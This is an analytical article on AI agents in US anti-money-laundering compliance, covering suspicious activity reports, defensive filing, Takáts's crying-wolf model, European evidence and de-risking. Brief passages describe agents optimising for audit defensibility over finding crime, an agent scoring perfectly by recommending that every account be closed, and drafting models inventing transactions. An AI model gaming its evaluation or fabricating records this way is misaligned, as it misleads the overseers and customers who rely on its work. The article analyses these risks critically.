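# AI agents in anti-money-laundering compliance: satisfying the audit or serving the purpose of the rule

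## How a suspicious payment becomes a report, and what AI agents now do

Money laundering is making criminal proceeds look like lawful income. Most countries require banks, payment firms and some other businesses to help detect it. These firms must identify their customers, monitor their accounts, and report anything suspicious to a state body called the financial intelligence unit. The American unit is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 182 members of the Egmont Group, the international network of such units. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, as later amended, requires firms in the United States to report to FinCEN by filing a suspicious activity report, or SAR.

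Much of this work is slow and clerical, and firms have begun to hand parts of it to AI agents. An AI agent here means a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as record searches, and then gives or proposes a decision. Supervisors can easily check whether a bank's files are in order, but they can rarely tell whether its reports helped to catch anyone. A firm that tunes an agent on supervisors' verdicts may therefore get better files without finding more crime.

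### From the new account to the examiner

Suppose a restaurant deposits a little under $10,000 in cash each weekend. When the owner opens the account, the bank runs know-your-customer (KYC) checks. It establishes who the owner is, who owns or controls the company if there is one, and what activity to expect in the account, which here means cash takings, card receipts, wages and payments to suppliers. It then rates the customer's risk. A business that takes mostly cash will usually rate higher than a salaried teacher, and a high rating brings enhanced due diligence, a set of deeper checks that the bank repeats from time to time.

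After that the bank monitors the account. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), a notice that estimates the labour behind SARs, divides the rest of the process into six stages, with the caution that real cases often return to earlier ones. The first is the monitoring system, which ranges from manual review to full automation. It issues an alert when a payment or customer matches a pattern worth reviewing, such as a run of cash deposits just below $10,000. A bank must send FinCEN a separate, routine currency transaction report whenever a customer's cash transactions in a day exceed that sum. People who want to avoid this report split their cash into smaller amounts, which is called structuring.

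A first reviewer then decides whether the alert is a false positive. If it looks real, the reviewer escalates it, and someone gathers more information and builds a case. For the restaurant, that could mean comparing the cash with the card receipts, the wage bill and the number of tables. More senior staff then decide whether to file a report or close the case. If the bank closes the case, it records why. If it files, it selects the supporting documents, completes the form and writes the narrative, a plain-prose account of who did what, when, where and how. The bank has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or 60 if it cannot yet name a suspect. If the activity continues, the bank must keep filing follow-up reports.

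FinCEN estimated that in 2019 firms reviewed about 5.6 million cases, filed first-time reports on 2.3 million and closed 3.2 million without filing. The split is rough because FinCEN applied a 42% filing rate from a 2018 survey of 13 banks to every kind of firm. It allowed more time for recording a decision not to file (25 minutes) than for evaluating the case (20 minutes).

In the last step, an examiner from the bank's supervisor inspects the compliance programme and a sample of files. US examiners work from a common manual issued by the FFIEC, the council through which US bank regulators set shared examination standards. Under the checklist in its *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, examiners check whether the bank has procedures for documenting decisions not to file. The manual, as quoted by BankersOnline, calls filing "an inherently subjective judgment" and directs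 examiners to the bank's decision-making process instead of individual decisions. That is sensible, because an examiner is no better placed than the bank was to know the truth about a restaurant. It also means that examiners judge the bank mostly on its written process. *Suspicious Activity Governance*, by Doeren Mayhew, a firm that tests banks' compliance programmes, describes examination reports in which examiners repeatedly fault banks for lacking evidence of continued monitoring after a SAR. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by the law firm Davis Polk, has criticised past supervision for its "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation".

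### The filing test, applied to the restaurant

The legal test turns on the firm's state of mind. In its current filing instructions FinCEN (2026) requires a report when a transaction, or a set of them, comes to at least $5,000 ($2,000 for most money services businesses, such as remittance firms) and the firm "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any one of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise money that does;
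- the customer has designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements, by structuring or otherwise;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for this customer, and the firm knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts;
- the customer is using the firm to facilitate a crime.

The words "has reason to suspect" mean that a bank cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody there was suspicious if the facts it had should have made someone suspicious.

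The Act sets out the purpose of the reports by authorising the Treasury to demand those that have "a high degree of usefulness" in criminal, tax and regulatory matters, or in intelligence work against terrorism. Investigators search the reports for names they already have, and sometimes open a case because of a report.

Suppose two restaurants each deposit about $9,600 every weekend. The first has eighty seats and is full on Saturdays. Its owner once heard that larger deposits mean paperwork, and keeps any extra cash in the safe until the next week. The second has a dozen tables, mostly empty, and deposits a drug dealer's cash.

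Under the text of the rule, both are reportable once the bank has reason to suspect that the owner is sizing deposits to stay under $10,000, even if the money is clean. FinCEN now says explicitly that deposits near $10,000 are not enough on their own to require a report. A report on the first owner would do little for the rule's purpose, because it would give an investigator almost nothing, while a report on the second could start a case. To tell the two apart, the bank has to compare the cash with the trade each business could plausibly do, which takes time and perhaps a visit.

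In the audit file, a reviewer could close either alert with the sentence "cash deposits are consistent with a restaurant business", or file a report on either with "repeated deposits below the reporting threshold suggest structuring". Each sentence gives a reason that an examiner can follow, but each fits both restaurants equally well. Audit defensibility is how well a decision and its record would stand up to an examiner's criticism, whether or not the decision helps to find crime. A careful investigation usually produces a defensible file, but a reviewer can also produce one with less work by skipping the investigation.

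Transactions below the currency-report threshold, as in this example, were the third most common reason that banks and credit unions ticked on their SARs in 2025, at 8.65%, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026).

### Missed cases and false alarms

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A missed case is a truly suspicious case that the reviewer closed, and a false alarm is an escalation or report about innocent activity.

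If the bank closes the alert on the dealer's restaurant, the mistake may surface years later, when police arrest the owner and trace the cash. The bank's records will contain both the deposits and the note that explained them away, and a prosecutor can calculate how much money went through. Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* (2024) describes the best-known recent example, in which US authorities fined TD Bank about $3 billion in October 2024, in part for wilfully failing to file SARs on $1.5 billion of transactions.

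Suppose instead that the bank reports the honest restaurant. Nobody is in a position to complain, because the law forbids the bank to tell the owner and, as FinCEN reminds filers, gives them complete protection from civil liability for the report. Jim Richards, a former head of financial crime compliance at Wells Fargo, told Simons (2025), in *SARs Report for 2024*, that every firm sanctioned over its SARs had filed too few or filed late, and that he had never heard of a sanction for filing too many. This is only one practitioner's recollection, though he was well placed to know, and it helps explain defensive filing, where a firm reports mainly to avoid criticism for not reporting. The error can still harm the owner, because under the examiners' checklist, repeated reports on one account are a reason for the bank to consider closing it.

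Banks also seldom find out which of their reports were useful. FinCEN says that in fiscal 2025, 11.7% of the investigations opened by the criminal arm of the tax authority began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing, usually a SAR, and that the FBI arrested 5,957 people with some tie to such filings. So some reports do get read and matter. But because these figures are counted from investigations rather than from reports, a bank cannot learn from them what became of its report on a particular restaurant, or what share of all reports helped anyone. FinCEN also gives general feedback by bringing banks and police together to discuss themes such as fentanyl. Butler (2026), in *More SARs, not better ones*, points out that banks have filed special reports on marijuana businesses since 2014, and there is still no clear public account of whether those reports led to anything.

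This makes it awkward to train or tune an agent. Firms hear examiners' criticism and are sometimes fined for missed cases, but they almost never learn that a report was useless.

### Drafting, recommending and deciding

Suppliers call a product an "agent" whether it drafts text, recommends an outcome, or decides the outcome.

Drafting is the most settled use of AI. KPMG's *Mind the gaps*, based on interviews with 20 compliance leaders at US banks in the first half of 2026, found that AI already fills in 50 to 70% of the text of SAR narratives in some uses. KPMG sells related services, so its figures deserve some caution. In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) describe a fuller drafting system. One component masks personal data, another proposes the type of crime, a planning agent calls up specialist agents for matters such as country risk or unusual payment speed,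 and another agent writes the narrative. The researchers built it this way because a language model working alone on messy cases invented transactions and contacts, even when told to add nothing. A last agent checks the draft for coherence and compliance with regulatory rules before an investigator revises it. These checks assess the quality of the document, and a human still has to judge whether the suspicion is worth an investigator's time.

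A recommending agent also proposes what to do with the case. At the payments firm OnePay, the agent analyses the transactions, searches the open web and writes a report with a recommended outcome, in the format the compliance team expects. An analyst always makes the final decision. The banking supplier FIS and the AI company Anthropic announced a similar tool in 2026, with BMO and Amalgamated Bank among the first users. A-Team Insight's *FIS and Anthropic Target AML Investigations with Agentic AI* describes it as assembling evidence and bringing the riskier cases to investigators.

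First National Bank of Omaha, with $34.6 billion in assets, is one of the better documented cases. Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, reported in June that the bank says agents halve the time it needs to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts. The supplier's own case study, Nasdaq Verafin's *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, gives the 50% saving only for enhanced due diligence and sanctions alerts. The bank's compliance officer, David Dawson, also says in the supplier's material that the agents identified every case that needed further review in the bank's quality checks. This gives some measure of missed cases, but it relies on the bank's own judgement of which cases needed review. Dawson adds in Nasdaq Verafin's brochure that documentation is now consistent across every case, "which strengthens our regulatory position". Consistent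 files are a real benefit, but they are also what an examiner sees.

One banker told KPMG that a computer "cannot be the last actor on an audit log" for a SAR decision, and Law360 likewise described the decision to file as a task for compliance staff. Both present this as something regulators expect, but the filing test refers only to what the financial institution knows or suspects and does not mention a human reviewer.

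Before that point, software is allowed more autonomy. FF News (2025) reported the launch of Nasdaq Verafin's "digital workers" for complex tasks, "including decisioning, with minimal supervision". KPMG's interviewees spoke of agents eliminating 80 to 90% of false-positive alerts in sanctions screening, which matches names against official lists. CUNA Strategic Services' *From Automation to Intelligence*, written for credit unions, says that most institutions start with a human making the final decision, and many later let the software decide lower-risk cases. It says this comes to feel like tuning a traditional monitoring system.

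That comparison has some merit, since people have never reviewed payments that match no monitoring rule. However, a validator can read a rule's threshold and test it, whereas an agent may close two alerts for two different reasons. A person also signs at the end of the process, when the bank files a report, so someone will normally see a false alarm before the bank sends it. But the bank can miss a case at first review if an agent closes the alert and nobody looks at it again.

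Even when a person reviews the model's recommendations, approving them can become a habit. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, found that bank leaders are starting to worry about staff who stop noticing mistakes because the model is usually right. An analyst who accepts nearly every recommendation has in effect handed the decision to the model, even if the audit log records a human review.

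### How many reports there are

Published totals for SARs differ by more than half a million, mainly because they don't all count the same reports. Forvis Mazars gives 4.1 million for calendar 2025, about 8% more than the year before. FinCEN gives 4.7 million for fiscal 2024 and 4.8 million for fiscal 2025, which ended that September. Butler explains that the lower figure covers only original reports. Follow-up reports on continuing activity, corrected reports and amended reports keep the original's number and are not counted. Together they add about 20%, which would raise 4.1 million to 4.9 million, close to FinCEN's figure given rounding and the different twelve-month periods. The same calculation works for the year before, when Simons found 3.8 million original reports.

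On the fuller count, filings have risen by about three quarters since 2019, when FinCEN received 2.75 million. The ten largest filers submitted about 45% of all SARs in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. Butler says the largest institutions file more than 500 a day, while the average community bank files less than one a week. If a few of the largest filers change how they use agents, the national total will change.

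Until now, the work of writing has been one of the few burdens an unnecessary report placed on the bank. Naik and colleagues cite a FinCEN estimate that the final stages of a single SAR take between 25 and 315 minutes. Agents remove much of that work, and Richards told Butler that they will bring more SARs, "not necessarily better" ones.

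## Fines and over-reporting by banks

The complaint that banks file too many poor reports is more than twenty years old. William Fox, then the director of FinCEN, made it in a speech to a conference of bankers and lawyers in October 2004 (*Remarks of William J. Fox*, 2004). He said that banks were filing more and more reports on activity that did not meet the legal test, often because their lawyers or risk managers had told them to, and he called this "defensive filing".

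Fox thought the banks were reacting sensibly. Regulators had recently imposed several large penalties, and federal prosecutors in Mississippi had just made one institution forfeit $40 million for missing and inaccurate reports. He argued that if banks came to expect criminal prosecution for regulatory failings, they would naturally report anything unusual. He also blamed examiners' methods, because FinCEN had heard too many stories of examiners judging a bank by how many reports other banks of its size had filed.

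A penalty for missed cases gives a bank a reason to report activity that might be criminal. If examiners also compare report totals, the bank has a reason to report anything at all, because a useless report counts as much as a good one.

Fox disputed the argument that more information can't hurt. He said weak reports lowered the value of the rest and put innocent people's affairs into a government database, though he acknowledged that storage was cheap and that better software might one day separate good reports from bad. He also said FinCEN had evidence of defensive filing, but the speech gives no figure for how common it was.

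### The crying-wolf model

Two years later the economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, turned the complaint into the first formal model of how states enforce money-laundering law through banks. The name comes from the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when the wolf did. The model has one bank, one government and one payment, which is either laundering or lawful. Events run in this order:

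1. The bank decides whether to monitor the payment, which costs money. If it does, it gets a signal, high or low, that is right more often than not.
2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which costs a further sum. The report is a bare yes or no, because a short form cannot carry everything the bank knows.
3. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
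4. If the investigation exposes laundering that the bank did not report, the government fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting a lawful payment.

Suppose that 1% of payments are laundering and that the signal is right 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a payment with a high signal then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and a payment with a low signal has a 0.11% chance. Even a payment with a high signal is probably innocent, but if the bank reports only those payments, the government can concentrate its effort on them. In the model, the best level of investigation is proportional to the chance of laundering, so the government investigates a reported payment about 74 times as intensively as an unreported one.

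If the bank reports every payment, the government still knows only that 1% of payments are laundering. It spreads its effort evenly and prosecutes the same amount of laundering as it would with no reports. With the numbers above, selective reporting leads to about seven and a half times as many prosecutions as reporting everything or nothing.

Whether the bank reports selectively depends on a simple comparison. Filing costs it *c*. Staying silent costs it nothing unless the activity is criminal, which has probability *p*, and the authorities also discover and punish the miss, which has probability *q*. In that case the bank pays the fine *F*. A bank that cares only about money therefore files when

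*p × q × F > c*

or, dividing both sides by *q × F*, when *p > c / (q × F)*. The product *q × F* is what the bank expects to pay for each criminal case it misses, called the expected penalty from here on. The rule says that the bank reports anything whose chance of being criminal exceeds the cost of a report divided by the expected penalty. Raising the fine lowers that bar, and so does making reports cheaper.

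### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A bank has 10,000 alerts. Of these, 100 are strong, each with a 50% chance of involving crime, and 9,900 are weak, each with a 0.5% chance. A report costs $100.

The bank files on a strong alert when half the expected penalty exceeds $100, which means an expected penalty above $200. It files on a weak alert when 0.5% of the expected penalty exceeds $100, which means an expected penalty above $20,000. Between $200 and $20,000, it files only on strong alerts. If the authorities catch one miss in a hundred, that range corresponds to fines of $20,000 to $2 million per missed case.

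Now suppose the financial intelligence unit can investigate 500 reports. When the bank files only on strong alerts, the unit investigates all 100 reports and finds 50 criminals. When the expected penalty passes $20,000, the bank files 10,000 reports that the unit cannot tell apart. Those reports cover about 99 criminals, but the unit can investigate only one in twenty and finds about 5.

In the example, half of the criminals are among the weak alerts, so a bank that files selectively misses them and is not reporting everything it should. The number of criminals found falls from 50 to 5 only because the unit cannot tell strong reports from weak ones. If it could rank them, it would take the 100 strong ones first, use its spare capacity on 400 weak ones, and find about 52 criminals. Over-reporting would then not harm detection, though it would still cost money and reduce privacy.

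The expected penalty can also be too low, because telling strong alerts from weak ones costs money. If reviewing an alert costs $20, reviewing all of them costs $200,000. By reviewing everything and filing on the strong alerts, the bank avoids the expected penalty on 50 criminals, at a total cost of $210,000. This is worth doing only if the expected penalty is above $4,200 per criminal. Below that, the bank saves money by not reviewing the alerts. The useful range for the expected penalty in this example is therefore $4,200 to $20,000.

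As fines rise, prosecutions first go up because banks start to monitor transactions, then fall back to where they began because banks report everything. Takáts calls this the "Information Laffer curve", after the idea in tax policy that revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up. In the model, very high fines are worse than very low ones because prosecutions are equally low but banks have also spent money on monitoring and paperwork.

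The useful range does not always exist. Takáts shows that it does only if *m*, the cost of monitoring, is small enough relative to the cost of a report:

*m ≤ c × (1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ)*

*α* is the share of payments that are laundering, and *δ* is the chance that the signal is right. If *α* is 1%, *δ* is 90%, and monitoring a payment costs more than about eight times as much as reporting one, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor payments is also large enough to make it report every payment it monitors.

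### Remedies, and what the model leaves out

The first remedy Takáts proposes is a lower fine. The bank in this model is an informant, not a criminal, and too strong an incentive only distorts what it reports, whereas most economic models of punishment favour heavy penalties as a deterrent. The second remedy is a safe harbour, a period in which supervisors promise not to fine banks that report well. The third is a fee for each report. Every extra report makes the others a little less useful, and the fee would make the bank bear that loss, which it otherwise doesn't. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that banks would still have a reason to limit their reports without paying more in total.

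The model implies, against political instinct, that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. A more worried government investigates harder, so it is more likely to discover laundering that a bank failed to report. If the fine stays the same, the bank's expected penalty rises. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States increased both investigation and fines.

Takáts thought the American record fitted the model. FinCEN's fines for neglecting SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because it covers only one country over eight years and includes no direct measure of whether the reports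 got worse. The September 11 attacks also changed much else about how investigators spent their time during that period.

Takáts also assumes that investigators use reports only to choose whom to investigate. When they search the database for a name they already have, a weak report on the right person may help, and ten thousand weak reports on other people do little harm. Dilution therefore matters less the more investigators use reports this way.

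### Inspections in Italy

The best test so far comes from Italy, where the financial intelligence unit grades every report it receives. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential data on 736 banks, 325 of which the central bank or the intelligence unit inspected on site in 2012 and 2013. The researchers, who work at those two institutions, examined whether inspected banks filed more reports afterwards and whether the additional reports were any good.

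Inspectors do not choose banks at random. Larger banks file more reports and may also attract more inspections, so simply comparing inspected and uninspected banks would mislead. The researchers' preferred method measures the change in each inspected bank's reports from the quarter before the inspection to the quarter after, then subtracts the change over the same quarters at uninspected banks. It gives more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones beforehand in size, region, type, payment volume and past reporting.

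By this measure, an inspection raised a bank's reports by about 18%, or 3.6 a quarter against an average of 20. The unit scores each report from 0 to 5, using an algorithm and its analysts' judgement. Reports scoring 0 to 2 rose by about 1.6 a quarter, and those scoring 3 to 5 by about 1.7. The share of high scores did not change by a statistically detectable amount. If banks had merely lowered their bar for reporting, most of the added reports should have scored low, but only about half did.

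The rise came after the 192 inspections that the authorities followed up with action, from a letter of reprimand to a proposed fine. Inspections that ended without any formal step had no clear effect. Larger banks reacted more than small ones.

Banks in Italy also grade their own reports. After an inspection, reports that banks marked as high-risk rose by 17%, while those they marked as low-risk rose by only 7%. The banks' own grades therefore improved, but the unit's grades for the same banks show no clear improvement. Gara and colleagues offer two explanations, though the data are not enough to tell which is right. The banks may have worked harder and sincerely believed that they were now catching riskier payments, or they may have wanted to look as if they were.

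The unit's score is also an early opinion, not an outcome. The journal version of the study, published five years later as *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), partly addresses this objection by adding data on what investigators did with the reports. The increase again extended to reports that mattered to investigators. The researchers also found what they call suggestive evidence that inspected banks became better at screening as well as more willing to file.

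Gara and colleagues set up their study as a test of the crying-wolf model. Their result contradicts the simple prediction that pressure brings only junk reports, but the model predicts junk only beyond a certain point. Below that point, more pressure makes a bank start looking, and the new reports are good. The median bank in the Italian data filed two reports in a typical quarter. Many of these banks were probably doing too little, and the authorities believed that the ones that drew formal action had something to correct. Inspecting a bank that is below that point will improve its reporting, but this is weak evidence of how pressure affects a large American bank that files more than 500 reports a day.

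*Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) cites contrary evidence from Italy, in research which concluded that Italian bankers probably were crying wolf. In 2009 Italy stopped relying on standard criteria for what to report and adopted the risk-based approach, under which a firm uses its own judgement and spends more effort on higher risks. Banks then reported more relative to their volume of business, and for about two years the unit dismissed a larger share of the reports it received. That share fell again after the unit installed a new system for processing reports. The dismissal rate reflects the unit's capacity as well as the quality of the reports, so it is weaker evidence than the before-and-after comparison of inspected banks. Both findings can be true, since one concerns a change of rules for every bank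 and the other concerns inspections of particular banks.

### The Dutch exception

Governments hoped that the risk-based approach would cut over-reporting. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *How to Dodge Drowning in Data?*, found that firms in most countries filed more reports, of lower quality, because they feared being punished for not reporting. The Netherlands was an exception. In Jensen and colleagues' summary of the comparison, Dutch reports fell and money-laundering convictions rose, while the opposite happened in the United States.

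Unger and van Waarden attribute the difference to legal culture. Dutch supervisors preferred to teach banks what was expected of them, while American supervisors relied on tough sanctions and an adversarial legal system. In terms of the filing rule, the Dutch approach lowered the expected penalty for an honest mistake and improved the bank's estimate of *p*. The legal-culture explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two countries cannot separate the effect of legal culture from that of their other differences.

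The Netherlands did not remain an exception. Some years later, Couvée reported in *Dutch FIU Overwhelmed by Blanket Reporting of Funds Tied to High-Risk Nations* that Dutch firms had filed hundreds of thousands of reports in a single year only because a transaction involved a country on the European Union's money-laundering blacklist. Fewer than 1% contained possible evidence of crime, and the reports overwhelmed analysts at the Dutch financial intelligence unit. A fixed rule required firms to report on the basis of the country alone, so they did not have to estimate the chance of crime, and fines had little to do with the over-reporting. The Dutch government wanted to scrap the rule.

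### Reports and convictions across Europe

If extra reports help, countries that receive more of them should convict more launderers. Jensen and colleagues tested this with figures on reports from 28 EU countries between 2006 and 2014 and on convictions up to 2016. They assumed a relation of the form

*convictions = A × reports^β*

with both counts per 100,000 people. *A* stands for how readily a country turns reports into convictions. If *β* is 1, doubling the reports doubles the convictions. If it lies between 0 and 1, each additional report adds less than the one before.

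Simply pooling all countries and years gives values of *β* up to 0.49, at which doubling the number of reports is associated with about 40% more convictions. This loosely fits the crying-wolf idea, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that prosecutors and courts can handle only so many cases.

The researchers then compared each country only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences in law and in how countries count. The link became stronger, with values up to 0.80. But both reports and convictions were rising across Europe in those years, and reports per head more than tripled on average. When the researchers also allowed for this common trend, the link disappeared. For average convictions over the three years after a report, the simplest estimate fell from 0.76 to 0.18, too small to distinguish from zero. They suspect that public and political pressure pushed banks to report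 more and prosecutors to convict more, without one causing the other.

The margin of error around 0.18 is wide, running from roughly −0.13 to 0.49, so the data are compatible with additional reports being useless or moderately useful. Conviction figures are missing for over 40% of the country-years, and for five countries entirely. Jensen and colleagues also point out that a conviction for laundering a few thousand euros counts the same as one that brings down a network, and that a report that leads to a tax case doesn't count at all. Still, the study undermines the habit of treating a rising number of reports as a sign of success, which they note in international evaluations of countries' systems.

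### Another explanation for high volumes

A bank may also file many reports because it has many criminal customers. Gao, Pacelli and colleagues argue in *Dirty Money* that banks under pressure for profit relax their standards, and that criminals notice and move to them. On their account, reports then increase even though these banks report a smaller share of what they see. In quarterly data on American counties, they found more SARs per head where local banks were less profitable, held less capital or faced more competition.

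To check that profits were the cause, the researchers used the shale boom, which brought some banks large inflows of deposits from regions where oil and gas production was growing. In other counties where those banks had branches, SARs per head fell by 4% to 9% for a typical difference in exposure. The result held when the researchers controlled for reports from casinos and money transmitters, which should track local crime.

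Gao and colleagues then tested whether banks file reports defensively, to protect themselves. They reasoned that if so, a high volume of reports should be followed by fewer penalties. Instead, counties with more SARs one year had a larger share of deposits the next year in banks with money-laundering violations. The researchers take this to rule out defensive filing.

That goes further than the evidence allows. The test assumes that defensive filing prevents fines, but a bank with poor controls may expect a bad examination, file everything it can in the months before, and still be fined for cases it missed earlier. It would show the same pattern. The finding does establish the narrower point that high reporting volumes in America carry some information about where the trouble is. A supervisor who saw a jump in a bank's reports would need to find out whether its customers or its legal advice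 had changed.

In Italy, formal action against banks that were doing too little produced additional reports about as good as the old ones, so supervision doesn't always produce useless reports. It is still credible that once a bank reports most of what it has real grounds to suspect, more pressure can only bring in weaker cases, and that pressure based on totals or fixed criteria will bring in weak ones from the start. For American banks, the support for this is mainly testimony, national trends and the logic of the filing rule. Nobody has repeated the Italian research for them, because no published American data set scores each report by its usefulness.

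### When a report costs almost nothing

In the filing rule, lowering the cost of a report has the same effect as raising the fine. With an expected penalty of $10,000, the invented bank files only on strong alerts, because it expects to lose $50 by staying silent on a weak one and a report costs $100. If an AI agent that drafts the report brings the cost below $50, the bank files on all 10,000 alerts, even though no regulator has changed anything. At $1 a report, the bank would expect to save money by filing on anything with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being criminal.

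A bank that wants to file more reports has many weak alerts to choose from. Gao and colleagues cite a 2018 industry survey in which banks reported only about 4% of the alerts their systems generated. At that rate, filing on every alert would multiply the number of reports by about 25.

Takáts predicted in 2006 that technology would probably make reporting cheaper and set off crying wolf, and suggested raising the reporting fee in response. In the example, a fee of $99 on a $1 report would restore the old behaviour exactly. Lowering fines would not work as well, because the fine also has to persuade the bank to review its alerts. The table extends the invented example to show why. The third column gives the expected penalty above which a bank does better by reviewing all its alerts and filing on the strong ones than by doing nothing. The fourth gives the expected penalty above which a bank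 that has reviewed its alerts files on all of them.

| Cost of a report | Cost of reviewing an alert | Careful filing pays above | Bank files everything above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $20 | $4,200 | $20,000 |
| $10 | $20 | $4,020 | $2,000 |
| $1 | $20 | $4,002 | $200 |
| $1 | $0.20 | $42 | $200 |

In the second and third rows, no fine gives the result the state wants, because any fine large enough to make the bank investigate its alerts is more than large enough to make it report them all. The fourth row shows that if agents make investigation cheaper in the same proportion as paperwork, a range of workable fines reappears. That range is much lower than before, so if the government left its fines unchanged, they would be too high.

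The effect of an agent therefore depends on which part of the work it does. An agent that only writes narratives lowers the cost of a report but not the cost of investigating. One that gathers evidence well lowers both, and may also make the bank's judgement more accurate. In Takáts's formula, raising the accuracy of the signal from 90% to 95% raises the maximum cost of monitoring from 8 to about 18 times the cost of a report. Drafting is currently the more established use, but it would have been more helpful for evidence gathering to come first.

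Agents also weaken one of the model's assumptions. Takáts assumed that a bank could not report a payment it had not monitored, because the form asks for details that only someone who had looked would know. That was reasonable in 2006, but an agent can now fill in the form and write a fluent account from the payment records alone, without anyone having asked whether the restaurant is busy on Saturdays. A bank could therefore file without investigating, which the model does not allow for. At $1 a report, filing on all 10,000 alerts unreviewed would cost the invented bank $10,000, while reviewing them at $20 each and filing on the strong ones would cost about $200,000. Skipping the review loses most of its appeal only if reviewing also becomes very cheap, as in the last row of the table, where careful filing costs $2,100 before any penalties for missed cases.

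The cost of a report will not fall to zero. If a compliance officer paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes reading and approving each one, a report will cost at least $10. After filing a report, the bank also has to watch the account, and it may lose a customer it wanted to keep. These costs still discourage some unnecessary reports, as the tedium of writing them used to. A bank that also automates the approval and follow-up removes most of them. How far an agent takes such costs into account, when its instructions don't mention them, depends on the feedback it gets.

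The state could respond by sorting the reports with its own software, as Fox hoped in 2004 and as the Italian unit was already doing by 2012. In the worked example, a unit that can rank reports loses nothing when the bank files on everything. But if the same kind of agent writes up strong and weak alerts in the same confident prose, the unit will find fewer differences in the text to rank them by. It would then have to rely on the underlying payments or on a grade supplied by the bank. Those grades may be unreliable. After the Italian authorities inspected them, banks marked a larger share of their reports as high-risk, but the unit's own scores did not clearly support the higher grades.

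## Closing the accounts of whole customer groups

A bank that worries about missing a case can either report the customer or stop serving them. De-risking means refusing or closing accounts for a whole category of customers instead of judging each one's risk. Closed accounts produce no more alerts to review, and an examiner will find little to criticise. But these customers still need to move money. They turn to another bank, a firm with weaker controls or cash, and the state loses the records and reports the first bank would have produced.

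### An account worth $5,000 a year

In a hypothetical example, a bank earns $5,000 a year from the account of a small money-transfer business that sends migrants' wages to their families abroad. Because the bank treats the whole trade as high-risk, a compliance officer reviews the firm's licence, its controls and a sample of its transfers every year, at a cost of $8,000. The bank loses $3,000 a year, so it closes the account. The owner's honesty makes no difference because an honest firm costs just as much to review. A larger firm that paid the bank $50,000 a year would keep its account even if it were a worse risk.

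If an AI agent can do the same review for $500, the bank makes $4,500 a year on the honest firm and has a reason to keep the firm as a customer.

That leaves out the risk of crime. Suppose the bank has 100 such firms, two of them launder money, and each launderer it keeps costs it an average of $500,000 in penalties.

| What the bank does | Result for the year |
|---|---|
| Closes all 100 accounts | $0 |
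| Keeps all 100 without reviewing them | −$500,000 |
| Has staff review each for $8,000, and finds both launderers | −$310,000 |
| Has an agent review each for $500, and finds both | +$440,000 |
| Has an agent review each for $500, and finds only one | −$55,000 |

A cheap review reverses the incentive only if it is also fairly accurate. In this example, the agent has to catch more than about 56% of launderers for the bank to earn more by keeping the group's accounts than by closing them. The saving may also be much smaller. If an agent only halved the $8,000 cost, in line with the time saving reported at First National Bank of Omaha, the bank would make $1,000 a year on an honest firm, and the agent would have to catch about 91% of launderers.

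Even if reviews were free, some honest customers would lose their accounts. The bank gains $5,000 by keeping an account but risks losing $500,000 if the customer is laundering money, so it does better to close any account with more than a 1% chance of laundering. A firm with a 1.5% chance would lose its account even though it is almost certainly honest. If new information raises the estimated chance for a whole group from just below 1% to just above it, the bank does better to close every account in the group.

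The bank as a whole would notice the lost income, but its compliance department may not, because supervisors judge that department on missed cases. An agent scored only on missed cases would get a perfect score by recommending that the bank close all 100 accounts.

### Who has lost accounts

The US Treasury's de-risking strategy of April 2023 listed customers much like the one in the example: small and medium-sized money-transfer firms, charities working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send few payments through American ones. The Treasury concluded that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions, which fits the arithmetic above, since a fixed review cost takes a larger share of the income from a small account.

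Charities seem to have their accounts closed less often than they run into other problems with banks. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an association of nonprofits, about two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with banks. Most of the trouble was delayed transfers, higher fees or extra paperwork, and about 6% had lost an account.

Correspondent banks hold accounts for foreign banks so that those banks can make payments abroad. In 2020, Tara Rice and two colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments grew. Banks withdrew more from countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit finance. Some of the withdrawal therefore followed real differences in risk, but a careful bank in a badly governed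 country could still lose its accounts along with the other banks there.

In 2022, the European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's national bank supervisors, issued an opinion on de-risking. It said that those affected include asylum seekers and charities, and warned that dropping entire categories of customers without considering them individually can be a sign of poor risk management.

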